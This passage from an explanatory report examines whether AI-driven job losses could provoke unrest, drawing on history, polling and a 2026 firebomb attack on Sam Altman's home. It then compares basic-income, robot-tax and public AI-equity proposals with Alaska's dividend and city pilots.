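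A protest vote is far from a revolution, and it may not bring redistribution either. Radical-right parties usually campaign on immigration and national identity, so workers who lost out to robots could help elect a government with no plan to share the income robots generate.

No well-known revolution has labour-saving machines as its generally accepted main cause. Theda Skocpol's study of the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions emphasises peasant revolts and states weakened by war or foreign competition. The case is stronger for the European revolutions of 1848. Weavers in Silesia had rioted four years earlier, and in 1848 German boatmen and carters attacked the steamships and railways that were taking their trade. But Helge Berger and Mark Spoerer (2001) attribute the revolutions mainly to a sharp rise in food prices between 1845 and 1847 and the slump that followed.

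Caprettini and Voth say that even riots over technological unemployment have been rare so far. They add that this calm is not inevitable, because most recent technology has displaced a small part of the workforce gradually, while threshing machines quickly took winter work from the largest group of workers in most English counties. History therefore gives good reason to doubt that ordinary automation leads to revolution, but it is a much weaker guide to a decade in which most people lose their wages, since that has never happened.

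### If nobody needs the workers

The workers in these cases had some power because employers needed their labour and governments needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. Several writers argue that AI could remove this power just when people need it most.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues make the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They observe that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to keep them running. If AI takes over the work, these systems can continue with less human involvement and respond less to what people want. The changes could also reinforce each other. A company that earned its money without workers could use it to lobby for weaker regulation, and a government that taxed the company would depend less on taxing voters' wages. This could happen without anyone planning it and without the AI systems being hostile.

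Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Some countries rich in natural resources treat their citizens badly because a government that gets its income from oil has little reason to pay for schools. Drago and Laine expect that once governments and companies everywhere get their income from machines, they will also lose the incentive to educate people, employ them or support them when they are out of work. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that became part of the series, says existing power structures could become permanent because newcomers would have no valuable talent to challenge them with.

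In the numerical example above, suppose automation triples total income to $12 million but cuts each worker's income to $5,000. A successful revolution that destroyed 40% of the economy would now give each worker $80,000. Suppose also that workers get nothing if a revolt fails. Before automation, rebelling was worth the risk only if it had at least a 75% chance of success, but after automation a chance of just over 6% would be enough.

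Automation therefore makes revolution more tempting, but it could also make success less likely. Strikes would no longer stop production, and cameras and software could identify organisers early. Machines might eventually replace soldiers too, and machines that simply followed orders would not change sides. Soldiers have often decided how a revolution ends. In February 1917 the Russian monarchy fell within days after troops in Petrograd joined the crowds they had orders to shoot. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who studied 323 campaigns to change a government or expel an occupier, found that non-violent ones succeeded about twice as often as violent ones, partly because they were better at persuading security forces to change sides.

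#### The time before leverage disappears

Workers may gain bargaining power before they lose it. If machines do nine of the ten tasks in making a table, the person who does the tenth can stop production by going on strike, until machines can do that task too. Electricians who connect data centres, for example, could have great bargaining power for some years, but this would do little for accountants who had already lost their jobs.

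This sequence is the best theoretical argument for taking "first" in Burry's post literally. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, people distrust promises of future payments when they do not expect to be able to threaten revolt again. Full automation would be an extreme case, because the threat might never return. Workers who understood this would demand something permanent while they were still needed, and would have a reason to rebel if they did not get it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a more general result by the political scientist Robert Powell, that large and rapid shifts in bargaining power can make negotiations fail even when both sides know all the relevant facts.

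The argument requires people to foresee their loss of power and act together, which is hard. So far AI seems to have affected hiring more than existing jobs, and graduates who haven't been hired have no workplace to organise. The basic model also leaves out the temptation to stay at home while others take the risks, because it assumes that the rebels can exclude anyone who doesn't join in from the benefits.

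It is also unclear what would count as a permanent guarantee. In the model, nobody can take the vote away once people have it. The Academy explains that real democracies last partly because parties and trade unions defend them and because citizens have more control over the army. Those defences would be weaker in a country with no workers for unions to represent and no human soldiers. Shares in AI companies would be a similarly weak guarantee, since their value depends on courts and a government that respect the owners' rights.

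#### Reasons to doubt the argument

If the effect of oil wealth depends on the institutions a country already has, the comparison with oil is less discouraging for rich democracies than the phrase "intelligence curse" implies. Norway was a stable democracy before it found the oil that pays for its public fund. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and did not find that growing dependence on oil and minerals generally made them more authoritarian.

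A government can fear its citizens even when it doesn't need their labour. When uprisings spread across the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of extra spending on housing, jobs and benefits, although it got most of its revenue from oil. It also banned protests. The model predicts this response from an elite that faces a temporary threat, and it came even though Saudi citizens could neither elect their national government nor legally strike. But the rulers still depended on human police and soldiers, so the case doesn't show what they would have done without them.

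Software has advanced faster than robots, so a government would probably still depend on human police for years after AI had taken much of the office work and left millions of graduates unemployed. Surveillance is the main exception, because software can read messages and recognise faces without a robot.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including Kulveit and colleagues', points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people steadily lose influence. If Burry is right, this assumption is weak, because a country in revolt might interrupt the process by destroying data centres, cutting off their electricity or electing a government that shuts them down. Gradual change could avoid provoking such a reaction, however, because there may never be a particular day on which people realise what they have lost.

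### Attacks and protests over AI

The most serious act of violence linked to AI in the first half of 2026 was an attack on the San Francisco home of OpenAI's Sam Altman. Around 4 a.m. on 10 April, someone threw a petrol bomb that set fire to an outside gate. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas, who is also accused of going to OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour after the attack and threatening to burn it down. Barr (2026) reports in *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* that prosecutors charged him with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard. Gunfire struck the house a few days after the first attack.

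The suspect's reported motive had little to do with work. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) quotes court documents that describe writings about AI's danger to humanity and "our impending extinction". Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that authorities said he had travelled from Texas intending to kill Altman. Someone can fear that AI will kill everyone without having lost a job to it, so the attack is poor evidence that lost wages would cause a revolution.

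The attack is also poor evidence of a movement. In June police were looking for a young woman who had asked the suspect's hotel for a late checkout, and who they thought might be an accomplice (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). Even if she was, the plot would have involved only two people. At a hearing on 8 July, a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing and new details emerged about the suspect's mental health (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*).

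Opposition to data centres involves far more people and is mostly peaceful. In a 2025 report, Data Center Watch counted 142 local opposition groups in 24 American states. It estimated that opposition had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. Residents usually object to higher electricity bills, water use, noise or the loss of farmland, and few are protesting about losing their own jobs. They work through planning meetings, lawsuits and local elections.

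These campaigns do show a source of leverage that is often missing from the pessimistic arguments. AI companies may stop needing workers, but they will still need land, electricity and permits, and local residents can sometimes withhold them. However, a company can build in another county or abroad, and a national government can overrule a town.

All of this is far from mass revolt, judging by the Swing riots. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 incidents in an England of about 14 million people, and the riots did not bring down the British government. The same rate per person in the United States would mean about 68,000 incidents within a year.

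A lack of visible unrest is only mildly reassuring. The economist Timur Kuran has argued that people hide their willingness to rebel until they see enough others rebelling, which is why revolutions often surprise even those who take part. Aidt and Franck trace the start of the Swing riots to three incidents in one Kent village on 3 August 1830, and their count peaks in November.

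## What the public wants and what governments have proposed

American workers could vote for a share of what machines produce, but only if enough of them want one and someone proposes a law to provide it. By December 2026 most Americans expected AI to destroy jobs and wanted the government to protect workers, but they preferred new jobs to payments when they had to choose. The largest plan before Congress would have paid each adult about 2% of a high income.

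### Worried about jobs, unsure about cheques

Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* (2026) reports that 71% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expected more. The 2026 figure comes from the 3,488 people who answered Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) between 22 and 28 June. *What is Work For?* (2026) reports that 40% of people in white-collar occupations were concerned about AI replacing them, compared with 29% of manual and service workers.

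About eight in ten adults want the government to make protecting workers a high priority in its approach to AI, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers. The question did not specify what protection means, so someone who wants to ban driverless trucks and someone who wants a universal income could both agree with it.

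Voters who want protection also have no obvious party to vote for. In the same poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) also reports that 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI.

Most people doubt the industry's promises. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) includes a question closer to Musk's forecast. On 10 March the firm asked 2,716 people whether they trusted leaders who say AI will create productivity "that benefits everyone", and 36% did and 56% did not.

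Support for cash payments depends heavily on the alternatives a poll offers. Blue Rose asked people to choose a single priority. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) let them select any number of seven policies, and Data for Progress asked about several uses for a tax on AI companies. InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* (2026) reports another Verasight question about taking half of AI companies' stock. The oldest of these results comes from SciPol's *Americans split on universal basic income for workers displaced by AI*.

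| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup and Northeastern University, published 2018 | Support a basic income for workers who lose their jobs to AI? | 48% yes, 52% no |
| Blue Rose, 11 March 2026, 6,594 people | Which should the government prioritise to protect people from AI job losses? | 54% creating good jobs, 17% direct income support, 15% neither |
| Verasight, 3–8 June 2026, 1,000 adults | Which of these AI policies would you ask for? | 40% a dividend for everyone from taxes on AI companies and data centres, 37% free retraining |
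| Verasight, June 2026, 1,690 adults | Make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund? | 69% yes |
| Data for Progress, July 2026, voters | Tax AI companies to pay for these programmes? | 74% yes for job training, 59% yes for a basic income |

The answers are compatible, since most people would rather have a job than a payment, but many would accept a payment as well, especially if AI companies paid for it. The rise from 48% to 59% does not show that support for basic income grew, because the later question specified that someone else would pay. The 69% figure is also uncertain. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* (2026) says that wording may have affected it, and a CNBC poll the same summer found voters wary of government ownership in companies, according to a headline in Opinion Today (2026).

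People still prefer work after hearing both sides. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) tested 79 economic policies, giving people a short argument for and against each. Afterwards, 61 of the policies still had more supporters than opponents. Policies on jobs and training did better than those on taxes, income support or public ownership. Fortune (2026) drew a similar conclusion from a May poll in which workers supported wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job.

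All these people were imagining a world in which jobs still exist. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* describes a Blue Rose survey that asked 12,000 Americans about a future much closer to Musk's, in which robots and AI do almost all paid work. The most popular answer on ownership was that every citizen should own an equal share of the machines. But even among young people, fewer than 30% welcomed the chance to do whatever interested them, and overall people preferred guaranteed jobs to a basic income. They liked Musk's idea of sharing the wealth more than his idea of optional work. The evidence on retirement suggests they might feel differently once nobody around them had a job, but a government would need their votes before then.

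Two votes are further reason to be cautious about the friendlier polls. In 2016, 77% of Swiss voters rejected a national basic income. In 2024, Oregon voted on a tax on large companies' sales that would have paid every resident about $1,600 a year, and almost 78% voted against it. Oregon voters had months to hear arguments that the tax might raise prices and damage the state budget. A universal high income would face the same arguments on a far larger scale.

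### What people want after learning their job is at risk

Opinion could shift as AI becomes more threatening. To test this, researchers in several experiments told some people about the risk of automation and compared their views with those of people who were told nothing.

The strongest evidence that fear raises support for payments comes from *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (Golin and Rauh, 2022). Golin and Rauh asked 4,284 American workers how likely they were to lose their job to machines within ten years, and the average answer was 35%. They then told half of the workers the average answer from an earlier survey of people in the same occupation. The more this average exceeded a worker's own guess, the higher the income tax and basic income the worker wanted. Workers who were told an average 50 to 100 percentage points above their guess wanted a tax rate 4 points higher and a basic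 income more than twice as large.

Surprises that big must have been rare, since average fear ranged from under a quarter to nearly a half across broad occupations. The bad news also made workers more likely to want to join a union but less likely to want to vote in the next presidential election, even though voting is how they would get the higher taxes and payments they now preferred.

Other experiments found much less. *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit, 2022) found that giving Americans a story about automation did not raise their support for government intervention. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific findings about automation and jobs, which made them less worried. The findings raised demand for policy among some people and lowered it among others, depending on their prior beliefs, so an average over everyone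 would hide much of the effect.

Part of the explanation is probably that Golin and Rauh told people about their own occupation, while a general story lets listeners assume that someone else will lose out. Even a personal threat doesn't always produce support for redistribution. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Anelli and others that showed workers a video of a language model doing the main task of their job. The workers became more favourable to taxing automation and regulating AI, but not to ordinary redistribution. If they think they can still keep their jobs, trying to stop automation makes more sense than asking for compensation.

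Voters who restrict AI might avoid mass unemployment peacefully, but they would also delay the abundance that, in Musk's forecast, would pay for the cheques.

Battiston and colleagues ran an experiment in late 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Among those who read no political statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. Reading a fictional politician's warning about job losses raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, while reading an optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6.

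They also measured whether people would act. About 43% said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did so on the website. The most popular petition was a balanced one that called for promoting AI and protecting workers. People who read an optimistic or balanced statement were about 3 points less willing to sign anything. Battiston and colleagues think this helps to explain why politicians had said so little about AI, because talking about it changed opinions without mobilising supporters. Their data predate the rapid progress of 2026, and reading a politician's statement gives people much less reason to act than being made redundant does.

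### Who would pay and who would own

The main proposals respond to a problem that the futurist Martin Ford described to Al Jazeera. *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026) summarises his point that consumers will need another source of money to spend if jobs no longer provide it. The proposals differ mainly in whether the government would tax the owners of AI or become an owner itself.

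*Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei of Anthropic supports long-term income for "a significant fraction of the labor force" if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers. He writes that taxes on relevant companies or a higher tax on capital gains could fund a universal basic income. His proposal is more cautious than Musk's because it depends on job losses that may not happen. It is also more specific because he identifies a source of money, although he doesn't give an amount.

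Altman's proposals have moved from taxes towards ownership. In a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, he suggested that every year large companies should hand over shares worth 2.5% of their value and landowners should pay 2.5% of the value of their land. The money and shares would go to every adult, and he estimated that each would receive about $13,500 a year within a decade. By 2026 he had come to prefer collective ownership, which he said could be "in compute or in equities or something else" (Weeks, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*).

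A share of compute would give each person the right to use or sell some of the world's AI capacity. The share would have to be a percentage, because a fixed number of tokens would soon be almost worthless if token prices kept falling as they have. Even a percentage would be harder to live on than cash, because recipients would have to find a buyer for their compute before they could buy groceries.

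In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that could pay citizens directly. On 5 June, President Trump told reporters on Air Force One that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner in the AI companies. *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Altman had been privately suggesting government ownership to officials since early 2025. Companies would donate the shares, and industry sources guessed at 1% to 5%. The government would probably need permission from Congress to hold them.

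Senator Bernie Sanders, the left-wing independent from Vermont, wants to make the transfer compulsory and much larger. He introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June. Newsday (2026) reports that it would apply to AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales, and to new companies once they reached that level. Each would pay a one-time 50% tax in stock. Sanders values the resulting fund at $7 trillion. An independent seven-member commission would hold the voting shares, and citizens would get a yearly dividend, according to The Online Citizen's *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms* (2026).

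The table assumes that a public fund pays out 5% of its value each year, shared among 270 million adults.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who owns the AI companies | Yearly amount per adult | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's federal cheques | The government, by issuing money | Present owners | Not named | A post on X |
| Amodei's income support | AI companies, or people with capital gains | Present owners | Not named | An essay |
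| Altman's 2021 fund | Large companies and landowners | The public, to a growing extent | $13,500 | An essay, since superseded |
| OpenAI's and Trump's public stake | Companies that volunteer | Present owners, less 1% to 5% | $2 to $8 from OpenAI's shares | No law |
| Sanders's fund | Shareholders of large AI companies | The public owns half | About $1,300 | A bill that Congress has not passed |

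The figure for OpenAI is based on private investors' $850 billion valuation in June. If every company covered by Sanders's bill donated 5% of its shares, the dividend would still be only about $130 a year.

Sanders's plan has an internal conflict. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, quotes him saying that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down", but the dividend would be largest if AI companies grew as fast as possible. A commission that used its votes to protect jobs would reduce payments to people who had already lost theirs. The threshold is also a problem, because the owners of a company with $199 million in AI sales would lose half their stake by selling a little more. They would have a strong reason to split the company or move it abroad.

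These proposals at least have supporters who rarely agree with each other. Nolan reports that Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, also wants the government to take 50% of AI companies' equity. Public ownership may therefore win more Republican support than cash payments would. In the Gallup and Northeastern poll, only 28% of Republicans supported a basic income for displaced workers, compared with 65% of Democrats.

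Members of Congress have also proposed two smaller ideas. Bonnie Watson Coleman, a Democratic representative from New Jersey, has proposed a three-year trial that would pay 10,000 people roughly the rent of a two-bedroom home. In October 2025 Sanders recommended a "robot tax" on large companies that replace workers. Palihapitiya expects people to go on working, which would make all of this unnecessary.

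### What governments have enacted

No country pays its citizens a universal high income. The Marshall Islands, a Pacific nation of about 40,000 people, started what is probably the first permanent national basic income in November 2025. It pays each citizen about $200 every three months from a trust fund set up mostly with American money. The program was meant to help with living costs and slow emigration, and was unrelated to AI.

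In December 2010 Iran began a larger program, cutting fuel subsidies and sending almost everyone a monthly payment that was at first worth more than a quarter of the typical household's income. The government did not raise the amount in line with prices, so inflation destroyed most of its value within a decade without any vote to cut it.

The United States has enacted a very small version of shared ownership. Under a 2025 tax law, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born between 2025 and 2028. The Dells and Ray Dalio have also donated to these accounts. If the $1,000 grows by 5% a year after inflation, it will be worth about $2,400 when the child turns 18, or two weeks of median full-time pay. In 2017, South Korea slightly reduced a tax break for companies that invest in automation. This is the usual example of a tax on automation, although it reduced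 a subsidy rather than taxing machines.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has the longest experience with the kind of fund that OpenAI and Sanders propose. In 1976, as oil began to make the state rich, voters amended its constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil revenues into a Permanent Fund. The state can invest this money and spend the earnings, but it cannot spend the money itself unless voters amend the constitution again. Since 1982 the state has paid part of the earnings to residents as an equal yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent decades.

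The dividend was so popular that politicians left it alone for more than 30 years. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could use some of the fund's earnings to pay for government, and 83% said no. But Alaska has no state income tax or general sales tax, and it ran short of money when oil prices collapsed after 2014. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed half of the dividend, cutting it from about $2,050 to $1,022. A state senator and two former senators sued. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the dividend was ordinary spending, so the legislature had to approve it each year and the governor could veto it, regardless of the formula in state law.

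Politicians have argued about the amount ever since. Mike Dunleavy won the 2018 election for governor after promising to restore the full dividend and pay back what people had lost, but the legislature mostly refused because schools and other services needed the money. The dividend reached $3,284 in 2022, when oil was expensive, and fell to $1,000 in 2025, when the old formula would have paid roughly $3,800.

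The fund has survived, and at more than $80 billion it is larger than ever. The payment proved vulnerable because the constitution protects the fund's capital but not people's claim to its earnings. A national AI fund's dividend could be vulnerable in the same way unless its founders protected it too. Shares that people held in their own names would be safer from a budget crisis, although poor owners might sell them.

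Alaskans responded to the cuts with lawsuits and votes, which counts against the idea that reducing a universal payment inevitably causes unrest. But they were losing a bonus of one or two thousand dollars, and most had other income, so their response is weak evidence of what people would do if a government halved their only income.

### City pilots and state bans

Stockton, a poor city in inland California, began using donations to pay 125 residents $500 a month in 2019. *Elon Musk Has a Point on the AI Economy* (Smith, 2026) describes the program as the start of a movement, led by the city's then mayor, Michael Tubbs, that spread to cities in 35 states. Many of those cities used federal pandemic relief, which they had to commit by the end of 2024.

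Republicans then tried to ban the programmes. Arkansas prohibited local governments from running them in 2023, and Idaho, Iowa and South Dakota did so in 2024. Democratic governors vetoed similar bills in Arizona and Wisconsin. The Texas Supreme Court blocked a scheme in Harris County, which includes Houston, before it could pay about 1,900 households $500 a month. Smith writes that the movement has been "on life support" since.

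Cook County, which includes Chicago, put $7.5 million into its 2026 budget to make its guaranteed income programme permanent. Even with no administrative costs, that would pay $500 a month for a year to only 1,250 of the county's five million people.

The bans show how quickly a cash programme can become a partisan issue, even when it is tiny and costs the state nothing. They are weaker evidence of what would happen in a jobs crisis. The pilots gave money to a few hundred people selected by local officials, often by income, whereas a universal payment would also go to supporters of the politicians who banned the pilots. Alaska, a conservative state, has kept its dividend for over 40 years.

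### Technology leaders and taxes

Critics accuse technology leaders of promising generous payments while resisting the taxes that would fund them. The harshest version is flyingpenguin's *It's Called Fraud*, which argues that the men who promise a universal high income will not accept even California's proposed one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth to pay for health care. Weeks makes the milder criticism that people who depend on a company for compute credits would have less control over their lives than citizens who tax it.

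Leaders' records vary widely, and Musk's is the worst. In 2021 he opposed a Senate Democratic plan to tax billionaires on the growth in their wealth, and suggested that the government would come for everyone else's money next. He answered critics by saying he would pay more than $11 billion in tax that year. His April 2026 proposal relies on issuing money instead of taxing anyone, and he has not said he would support a tax if doing so proved too inflationary.

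Amodei has repeatedly proposed taxing his own industry. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI companies might pay about 3% of their revenue to the government for redistribution, and acknowledged that this was not in his financial interest. In a January 2026 essay he warned other billionaires that if they did not support a well-designed tax, they would get a bad one designed by a mob. This is close to the theory that elites make concessions to prevent a revolution. He and Anthropic's other founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. But a 3% tax is small. On $1 trillion of annual revenue, it would raise about $110 per adult.

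Altman now asks less of AI companies than he did in 2021. His plan that year would have required them to give up 2.5% of their value every year, while the plan OpenAI published in 2026 relies on a single voluntary gift. Nolan points out that donating shares before a stock market listing would cost OpenAI relatively little and earn it political goodwill. Collective ownership could still be worth more to the public than a tax if the stake were large enough, and Altman has not ruled out a larger one.

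In January 2026 Palihapitiya argued that the Californian tax would drive billionaires out of the state and leave the middle class to pay. The charge of hypocrisy doesn't apply to him, because he has not promised anyone a high income. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who would owe billions under the tax, said he was perfectly fine with it.

Someone who opposes that levy might still support a national tax, because rich people can leave California much more easily than they can escape federal tax, which applies to American citizens wherever they live. A fairer test is whether a leader who predicts mass unemployment supports any compulsory transfer big enough to replace the lost wages. Altman's 2021 plan came closest, at about a fifth of the $64,000 used here as a high income.

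### How far the plans are from a high income

Sanders's bill is the largest concrete proposal before Congress, and its dividend of about $1,300 a year would replace 2% of the $64,000 that a median job pays. To pay each recipient the full $64,000 at 5% a year, the fund would need about $346 trillion, 49 times Sanders's estimate of its size.

The comparison is less bleak if Musk is right about the technology, because a stake in AI companies gains value as they grow. Suppose that AI ran the whole economy and its owners kept 40% of GDP as profit after costs. A fund that owned half of those companies would receive 20% of GDP, enough for the $64,000 payment once output had grown to 2.7 times its present size. At the same output, a 5% stake would provide $6,400. Both figures assume that the companies paid out all their profits and never diluted the public's share by issuing new stock.

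If Musk's premises are right, the law that comes closest to delivering his universal high income would take half of the companies he expects to produce it. But it would do little for the transition. Someone who lost an office job in 2028 would have to live for years on savings, unemployment benefit and a dividend of about $25 a week.
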